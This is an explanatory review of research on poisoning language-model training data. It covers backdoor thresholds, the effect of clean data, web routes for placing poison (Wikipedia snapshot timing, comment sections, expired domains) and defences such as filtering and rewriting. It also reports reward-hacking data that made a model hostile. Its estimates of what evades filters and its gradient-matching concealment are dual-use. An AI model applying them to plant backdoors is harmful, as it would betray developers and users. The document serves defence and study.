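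The count is a less reliable guide to whether a model learns facts from ordinary text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, a fact's frequency predicts whether the model recalls it, and that the relationship grows stronger later. *LMEnt* (2025) found many exceptions. A 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times and forgot some that appeared over a thousand times. It learned the highest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. So the number of mentions matters, but their timing and wording may matter too.

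None of these three studies separates the count from the share, but an older one, *Data Contamination* (2022), does so on a small scale. It mixed copies of a test set into Wikipedia text and measured how much a model benefited from training on the answers. Ten copies over five passes through the data had about the same effect as 50 copies in one pass. The model trained on each answer 50 times in both cases, but it processed five times as much Wikipedia text in the first.

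In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a clear case where the share determines whether a model learns. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model recalled almost none of them after 32 billion tokens. It still recalled almost none when they extended a run with 20% biographies to 512 billion tokens, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

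When biographies made up more than 40% of the training data, halving their share roughly doubled the training needed to learn them, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the training needed rose much faster, at least exponentially as the share fell. Gu and colleagues think this is because a small model has limited capacity and reduces its average error most by using it for common patterns, so each biography is too rare to be worth storing. The threshold was lower for larger models.

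The 20% of the data that was too little here was divided among 320,000 people, so each biography made up only about 0.00006%. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor made up 0.00016%, and all were examples of the same association. That is about 2.6 times the share of a single biography, in a model nearly 200 times as large. If the capacity argument also applies to backdoors, there is some share below which no number of poisoned documents would work. A backdoor as simple as producing gibberish probably needs very little capacity, so that limit may be far below any share tested so far.

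### What larger models contribute

Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are the main direct evidence that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. The higher floor in *Memorization Without Overfitting* suggests that they also forget less. Both effects would help a fixed number of poisoned documents remain effective as models and corpora grow together.

For example, if $T$ were 100 billion tokens at every model size, and all models learned equally from each document, the 13-billion-parameter model in the from-scratch study would have needed about 2.6 times as many documents as the smallest one. It did not need more, so either forgetting was slower than that at every size, or the larger model learned more from each document or forgot less.

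Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also predicted whether poisoning succeeded when only the amount of clean data changed.

The evidence that a backdoor needs a certain number of gradient steps is weaker. It comes mainly from the Pythia tests of denser batches, and no one has varied the number of poisoned steps while keeping everything else fixed.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

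In the cases covered so far, clean data either weakened a backdoor or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe fine-tuning experiments in which the backdoor barely appeared without clean data. They began with subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so these poisoned examples contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on the lists and asked it everyday questions in English.

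After ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists to the training data. The original model had written these without the instruction, in response to prompts that did not contain the name. With the clean lists included, the model gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others.

Adding clean examples also adds training steps, so the researchers checked whether longer training could explain the result. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the full mixture, still gave 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4.0%. The check rules out longer training as the explanation for the main result, but the researchers did not repeat it for smaller amounts of clean data.

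They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Behaviour tested with the trigger | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| German answers, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other digits as 7, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

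For the 19th-century persona, the poison was 600 examples that answered a request for a bird species with an outdated name from an 1838 book. The 20,000 clean examples answered similar requests with names from the same book that are still in use. Another language model judged whether the answers showed the persona, and it was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted as positive in the Gemma runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. So the true rate may be well below 71.9%, but the increase from 8.1% is too large for leniency alone to explain.

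The harmful answers came from training on reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring rule for a task without doing the task properly. The trigger was a system prompt requesting this behaviour. Developers sometimes add such prompts during training so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and doesn't show it elsewhere. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model before this training. When 194 were poisoned and 776 were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one.

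This is the smallest increase, but both training sets were the same size, so the number of steps can't explain it. A developer who tested the poisoned examples separately would have found almost nothing wrong.

For the backdoor to form, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. Thousands of clean examples on other subjects may therefore not help the attacker, even though a similar number of close matches creates the backdoor.

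### Enough poison to learn from

Clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to answer in German:

| Poisoned lists | German answers, average of each run's highest rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 21.3% |
| 650 | 40.7% |
| 1,500 | 78.0% |
| 5,000 | 86.7% |

The model saw each list ten times, so 500 lists meant 5,000 exposures. Using different lists each time worked about as well as repeating the same ones. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave 84.0%, while ten passes over a tenth as many gave 72.0%. This agrees with *Data Contamination*, where the number of exposures also mattered more than the number of copies.

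Near this minimum, the amount of clean data matters again. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached success rates of 10% and 24%, while two runs with 200,000 reached 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, each run's highest rate stayed between 42% and 62% for all amounts of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model, clean data similarly made a real difference only at the lowest poison counts. The count therefore seems to predict success best when the attacker has well over the minimum.

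In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report a threshold at a familiar number, 250 training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on number sequences generated by a version they had trained to agree with users' false statements. The rate of such agreement jumped to about 94% with 250 sequences and stayed roughly level up to 8,000.

The match with the 250 documents in the from-scratch study is probably a coincidence. Vir and Bhatnagar tested only seven amounts, and the next one below 250 was 100. Their sequences had no trigger. They also mixed no clean data into the poisoned sets, so the share was always 100%. Their result supports a sharp threshold in one small model but doesn't help to decide whether the count or the share matters more.

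### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect of clean data with ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients while penalising large ones. Their model has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so those examples alone don't show which one causes the German trait. The clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, which shows that the task isn't the cause.

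Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of the trait that the model attributes to each feature, and set the full trait to 1. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fit minimises

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where the task alone should produce nothing. The number $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The last two terms are the penalties that keep the model close to its original state. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a much stronger feature of each prompt than a single name.

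Setting the derivatives to zero gives the part that the model attributes to the trigger:

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the values Clarke and colleagues use as an illustration, the results are:

| Training data | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 unrelated clean | 0.96 | 0.03 |
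| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 matching clean | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 400 poisoned, 100,000 matching clean | 0.00 | 0.21 |

An everyday question can contain the name but doesn't ask for a list of numbers, so only the last column affects the answer. With poisoned examples alone, the regression fits nearly the whole trait but assigns it to the wrong feature. These values measure the strength of the trait and don't predict how many answers will be in German.

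Measurements inside two of the models fit this explanation. The researchers measured how far each model's internal state moved in the direction that corresponds to an instruction to speak German. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small whether or not the prompt contained the name. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large with the name and nearly absent without it.

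The formula suggests another reason why clean data might stop mattering. As the number of matching clean examples grows, $b_{\text{trig}}$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' training data already contained plenty of contrast. In pre-training, normal text came before each trigger, and in the harmful-compliance experiments, the data included a refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example. Adding more clean data may not have made the trigger's role any clearer.

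This is only an inference, since Clarke and colleagues tested no pre-training. The regression also ignores the order of the examples, so it can't represent forgetting. It doesn't explain why Gemma learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones, or why Qwen3-8B didn't learn it from 500 lists when the batches were small. The researchers treat it as a simplified hypothesis.

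### General damage depends on the share

If the aim is to make a model worse at everything, clean text counteracts the poison on every input, and the share of poison matters much more than it does for a backdoor. Halder and colleagues measured this damage, $\Delta$, as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, so a rise from 10 to 10.5 is 0.05. $\Delta$ grows roughly as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of training tokens.

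The share enters through the quantity that training minimises, which is the average error on the mixture:

$$L_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

Multiplying both the clean and the poisoned text by ten leaves this average unchanged, whereas multiplying only the clean text by ten cuts the weight of the poison by nearly a factor of ten. The average for a backdoor has the same form, but clean text gives the model almost no information about how to respond to inputs with the trigger, so even when $\varepsilon$ is very small, the model has only the poison to learn from for those inputs.

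Halder and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the damage from a small share $\varepsilon$ of poison grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The error on clean text is at its lowest point before this move, so its curve is flat there, and the move raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. But the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers, so at least one of the conditions must fail in those models.

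One suggested explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples also limits the poison, but loses some of this information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, and this can produce a fractional exponent. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when data is limited relative to the number of parameters, and $2-2/q$ when data is plentiful. Here $q$ describes the tail, and a smaller value means more extreme examples.

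For $q = 3$, these exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. A tenfold cut in the poisoned share would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 or 21, compared with 100 under the square rule. Halder and colleagues present the link between this simplified model and real language models as a hypothesis. In their language models, both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A larger $C$ means more damage, but a larger $a$ means less damage at small shares, so these trends don't show whether larger models are more robust.

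### False beliefs on topics that clean data covers

Attempts to plant false beliefs fall between these two cases. They target a particular subject, as a backdoor does, but clean text often covers that subject correctly. The formula $K/(K+M)$ suggests that the relevant share is the poisoned fraction of the text on that subject, not of the whole corpus.

The existing experiments roughly fit this. In Churina and colleagues' tests on well-known facts, false answers became more common as the share of false passages rose. The rates were mostly higher than the formula predicts, but they didn't jump at a fixed count. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary the number of true passages while holding the number of false ones fixed.

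If the formula is even roughly right, the number of poisoned articles an attacker needs depends on what kind of data is added as a corpus grows. Suppose a developer doubles the training data by collecting more web pages of every kind. An attacker spreading a false claim about vaccines would then need about twice as many articles, because the number of accurate ones has also doubled. If the developer instead doubles the corpus by adding only computer code, the number of accurate vaccine articles stays the same, so the same number of poisoned ones should still have much the same effect, apart from any forgetting. Scaling Alber and colleagues' 2,000 vaccine articles in proportion to the whole corpus may therefore overstate or understate the number an attacker would need.

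Training data contains few accurate documents about a new product or a little-known person, so a false claim about either should behave more like a backdoor, and its success should depend mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues' declarations are an extreme example because they describe a rule for an invented trigger that appears in no other text. A developer could later weaken such a false claim by adding accurate documents on the subject, but would first have to notice the claim.

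## Whether an attacker can place enough documents, and what defenders can do

In all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there from outside, and much of what people publish on the web never reaches a training run. The models in the October 2025 experiment trained on all 250 poisoned documents. An attacker would have to publish more than that to get 250 into the training data, and how many more depends on the developer's pipeline.

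### From documents published to documents trained on

Let $p$ be the share of an attacker's documents that reach the training run. It is the product of the chances of passing each step:

$$p = p_{\text{crawled}} \times p_{\text{extracted}} \times p_{\text{filtered}} \times p_{\text{sampled}}$$

Before a planted document can be used in training, a crawler has to visit the page, the software that extracts its text has to keep the planted part, the page has to pass the filters (including the removal of duplicates), and the developer has to include it in the training sample. If a fraction $p$ of the published documents get through all these steps, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the run must publish about $250/p$. The values of $p$ below are illustrations and don't describe any particular developer.

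| Share that survives | Documents to publish |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 million |

An attacker who publishes exactly $250/p$ documents has only about an even chance of getting 250 through. Publishing 11% more raises that chance to about 95% if the documents survive independently of each other. But independence is doubtful, because documents produced in the same way tend to pass or fail together. A filter that detects their shared pattern could remove nearly all of them, and the attacker might not find out until the model is released, if ever.

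### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker can get data into a training set. They examined ten large datasets, mostly of images with captions. Many such datasets are lists of links, and the files stay on other people's websites. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses, so people who download the dataset later get the new images. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They checked two of the datasets for signs of this attack and found none.

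Their other attack affects text. Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot could therefore end up in the training data even if editors revert it within the hour. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else stopped them. They add that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Many of the smaller Wikipedias they studied were easier to poison, and the estimate for the most vulnerable was 25.3%.

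The 6.5% estimate matters more if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% is about 400,000 documents, or 1,600 times the 250 used in the from-scratch experiment. If 6.5% of malicious edits survived, an attacker would need only about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into a snapshot. However, each edit would have to insert hundreds of words of nonsense to match the October 2025 documents, and editors would probably notice thousands of such edits within a day.

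### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues therefore examined the comment sections on other people's pages, which cover far more of the web. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack by taking pages from Common Crawl, replacing existing comments with short planted questions and answers, and running the pages through the publicly available software used for Dolma 3. Each figure below is a share of what passed the previous step.

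| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | about 0.13% |

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

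The filters let planted comments through because they evaluate whole pages. The planted text averaged 37.5 words on a page someone else had written, so whether the page passed depended mostly on the other text. When the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had failed, the comments weren't significantly more likely to get through. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either, presumably because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

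The estimate of 190,000 pages could be too high or too low. An attacker who can recognise pages with comment sections could skip the other 96.6% and post only about 6,300 comments. But in the researchers' separate tally of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the number of pages to try rises to more than 800,000. The estimate also leaves out moderation, the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears, and any sampling by the developer.

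It is less certain that 250 surviving comments would produce a working backdoor. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain roughly 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 in the October 2025 documents. If success depends on the number of tokens, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try more than 6 million pages. The planted comments were also fluent English, and the simulation doesn't show how many pages containing hundreds of tokens of gibberish would pass the filters.

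To see how such comments might affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained the models described earlier to prefer one brand or company over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) shifted by 19.0 percentage points after pre-training, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Larger models therefore lost more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor persisted more strongly through post-training in larger models. The difference may arise because ordinary text and fine-tuning data can contradict a preference between well-known companies.

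The same researchers found that attackers can't get text into a training corpus through online adverts, even if millions of people see them. They checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertisers' text, because the browser loads adverts separately after the page itself.

### Propaganda networks and activists

There is real-world evidence that an organised publisher can get thousands of documents crawled. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If 1% of those 40,000 survived filtering and sampling, about 400 would reach a training run.

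But these figures only show what was crawled, not how many articles passed any developer's filters or what effect they had on a model. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, particularly in languages with less training data. This is plausible, but training data also contains competing coverage of the same political events, so the 250-document result is a poor guide to how many articles it would take.

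Activists have also set out to sabotage AI models. Futurism reports that Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting poisoned text. According to the project's anonymous source, its members work for major US AI companies. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which reproduces part of a report by The Register, says that Anthropic's October 2025 study inspired the project by showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality.

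The 250 documents in the study left the models' output normal without the trigger, so the study doesn't show that so few documents can damage a model generally. General damage depends much more on the share of poisoned text. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August. To poison 0.1% of Olmo 3's main training data, each follower would have to get about 129,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, past the filters. Software can easily generate that much text, but quality filters are designed to remove meaningless text.

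Most reported successes involve search. AdNews says that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Pre-training takes far longer than a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search. Deleting the page should therefore eventually stop the false answer, whereas poison in a model's weights would remain.

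Some website owners aim only to make mass scraping uneconomic. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a program that serves nonsense to AI companies' crawlers for this purpose. It could work without damaging any model if filtering out the nonsense costs developers more than the site's real text is worth. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes such efforts as a growing movement. But no one appears to have published measurements showing that activists have changed a trained model.

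### Who can reach each stage of training

Fine-tuning takes fewer poisoned examples than the from-scratch experiments did, but far fewer people can supply them.

| Stage | Ways in | Smallest amounts that worked | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | web pages, comments, Wikipedia edits | 250 documents for gibberish | most published text never reaches the run |
| Continued pre-training | the same, or a specialised collection | unknown for thinly spread poison | depends on who chose the text |
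| Fine-tuning | a contractor, an uploaded dataset, an insider, conversations with users | 50 to 90 examples for language switching | getting access, and human review |

For a contractor whose work goes straight into a fine-tuning set, $p$ is close to 1. They might need to write fewer than a hundred bad examples, while someone relying on web comments might have to try hundreds of thousands of pages. The contractor also knows roughly what the developer is training the model to do, and there is less later training on clean data to weaken the backdoor.

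A company knows which contractors wrote its fine-tuning examples and can check their work. One person spending a minute on each of 10,000 examples would finish in about 167 hours, but nobody can check billions of web pages this way. Public datasets uploaded by strangers are probably the weakest point in fine-tuning, because an attacker who uploads one controls every example in it, and developers may adopt it without reading much of it.

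Hu and colleagues studied poisoning during pre-training, even though it needed far more documents than poisoning later stages, because ordinary web users can't reach those stages. The lower counts for fine-tuning therefore don't show that attackers are more likely to target it. An outsider with time and automated tools may still find it easier to place many documents on the web than a few in the fine-tuning data.

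### Controlling sources and filtering text

Developers can prefer sources they trust and give less weight to anonymous text, but a trusted source can change after they approve it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Anyone downloading the dataset can then discard files that don't match. The maintainers of six datasets in the study have since done this.

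Checking files against their original hashes works against expired domains but also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often only in size or format. Ordinary web pages change even more often, so the method suits fixed collections better than a fresh crawl.

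For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back while editors remove vandalism. With a day instead of five minutes, editors would catch 90% of malicious edits, up from 50%. An attacker could still choose articles that few people watch. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors and no trusted earlier version to compare a page with.

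Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive crawls to find newly added comments. Site owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. Since 85% of the pages with comments in their tally ran on WordPress, changes to that platform would have a wide effect. These ideas are sensible, but the researchers didn't test them. Removing comments would also remove useful discussion, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who runs a website.

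A fixed count also makes filtering difficult. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach a filter, it has to catch more than 96% of them to let fewer than 100 through, and 100 was too few to change the model in the from-scratch runs. If 25,000 reach it, it has to catch more than 99.6%. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document.

False alarms are less of a problem. A filter that wrongly removes one clean page in a thousand would remove a million pages out of a billion, which would hardly harm the model, so developers can filter aggressively. Investigating an attack this way would be much harder, because the 250 poisoned pages would be mixed in with a million clean ones.

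The best measured evidence for a cleaning step concerns rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested it on pages that had already passed the quality filters:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
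| A plain claim that one thing is better than another | 65.3% |

If 1.2% of gibberish documents survive rewriting, an attacker would need about 21,000 to reach this step for 250 to get through. Rewriting therefore looks very effective against the kind of poison used in October 2025, provided the developer doesn't also train on the original pages. It offers much less protection against false claims in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues' declarations are closer to such claims, and nobody seems to have tested whether they survive rewriting.

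### Searching for triggers

A developer who knows the trigger can search the corpus for it. Without knowing it, they could look for rare strings that are repeatedly followed by similar text. But many usernames, product codes and error messages also appear a few hundred times in a large corpus, and a trigger made of ordinary words may not look odd.

Testing the finished model isn't much easier. Even a three-token trigger has 125 trillion possible combinations if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that an agent's trigger may depend on its tools, its permissions or what happened several turns earlier. A model that passes tests in a chat window may therefore behave differently once it is part of an agent.

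The attacker can also leave the trigger and the planted behaviour out of the training text entirely. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed this with models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. They wanted each model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Instead of including that pair, they searched for other text that would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they maximised

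$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\big)$$

where each $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient that the model would get from training on that text. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point in exactly the same direction. The concealed examples from 2020 used a similar idea in fine-tuning.

Bouaziz and colleagues succeeded by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In the 360-million-parameter model, a rate of 0.003% meant only about 290 sequences, counting repeats. That is close to 250, but the standard of success was much lower, because the secret tokens only had to rank among the model's 20 most likely predictions. This suited their purpose of letting the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it.

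A search for the secret text would find nothing in this corpus, but the poisoned sequences looked like nonsense, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The method also requires a lot of computing and knowledge of how the target model splits text into tokens. At present, it is more a reason not to rely on searches for known strings than a practical threat to a filtered corpus. Checking examples one at a time also has a limit, because in *Homeopathic Learning*, the harmful effect appeared only when clean examples accompanied the poisoned ones.

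### Limiting damage after training

If poison reaches the model, developers can try to train the behaviour away, but the experiments on later clean training suggest that this works best when they know what to correct. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command, and other software can inspect that command first. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only certain commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. Matsuoka similarly points out that an agent without permission to delete protected files can't delete them by itself, however the model was poisoned.

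This is the most convincing of the general defences, because the developer doesn't need to find the poison or guess the trigger. But the case for it rests on reasoning about how agents work, and Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these controls against their poisoned models. Human confirmation may be weak in the situation where their attack worked best, because running a downloaded script can look normal to a user who asked the agent to set something up. Controls on commands would also miss a coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw to a program, because the user asked it to edit code.

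### Two readings of the 250 documents

Large models may be easier targets than small ones. The developer of a larger model usually collects more text, which gives an attacker more places to publish, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. Larger models may also learn more from each document. Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger with model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

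Making a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish is arguably weak evidence about the systems people use today. The model was small by current standards and had no realistic post-training. Its training data also contained all 250 documents by design, whereas a commercial developer's filters might have removed most of them. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents can compromise a frontier model, although an essay from The Conversation, reprinted by SoylentNews, says they could compromise models "of any size".

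These readings conflict less than they seem to. The experiments give good reason not to assume that a huge corpus dilutes a backdoor until it is harmless. But they don't reliably show how many documents an attack on a frontier system would need, since the behaviour would probably be harder to plant there and outsiders don't know $p$. For most attackers, a low $p$ is probably a bigger obstacle than needing 2,500 documents instead of 250. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material into the training data, and that the exact number of examples mattered less.

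Matsuoka looked for a public case of a complete attack, in which a hidden behaviour lay dormant in an agent until a trigger caused widespread damage, and found none up to 5 August 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no incident to report, and developers who found one might not announce it.

### Responses from developers and governments

When Anthropic published the 250-document result in October 2025, it called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. This advantage depends on the developer doing the inspection and having some idea of what to look for. Attackers can also test their text against filters developers have made public, although Graf and colleagues had little success improving planted comments this way.

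Anthropic also called for defences that work against a constant number of poisoned samples. The closest thing to a developer's view from 2026 is a paper by Hu and colleagues, which has four co-authors at Anthropic. They recommend treating the origin of pre-training text as part of an agent's security, and warn developers not to assume that post-training will remove any poisoning. These are the research team's conclusions and don't commit Anthropic to any particular safeguard.

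No government body appears to have published guidance in 2026 that responds directly to the evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The April 2026 essay reprinted by SoylentNews notes that the EU's AI Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. The relevant article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk and doesn't specify how many poisoned documents a system must withstand. The essay describes the law as less clear for individuals who poison data as a protest, though US or UK computer-misuse laws might apply.
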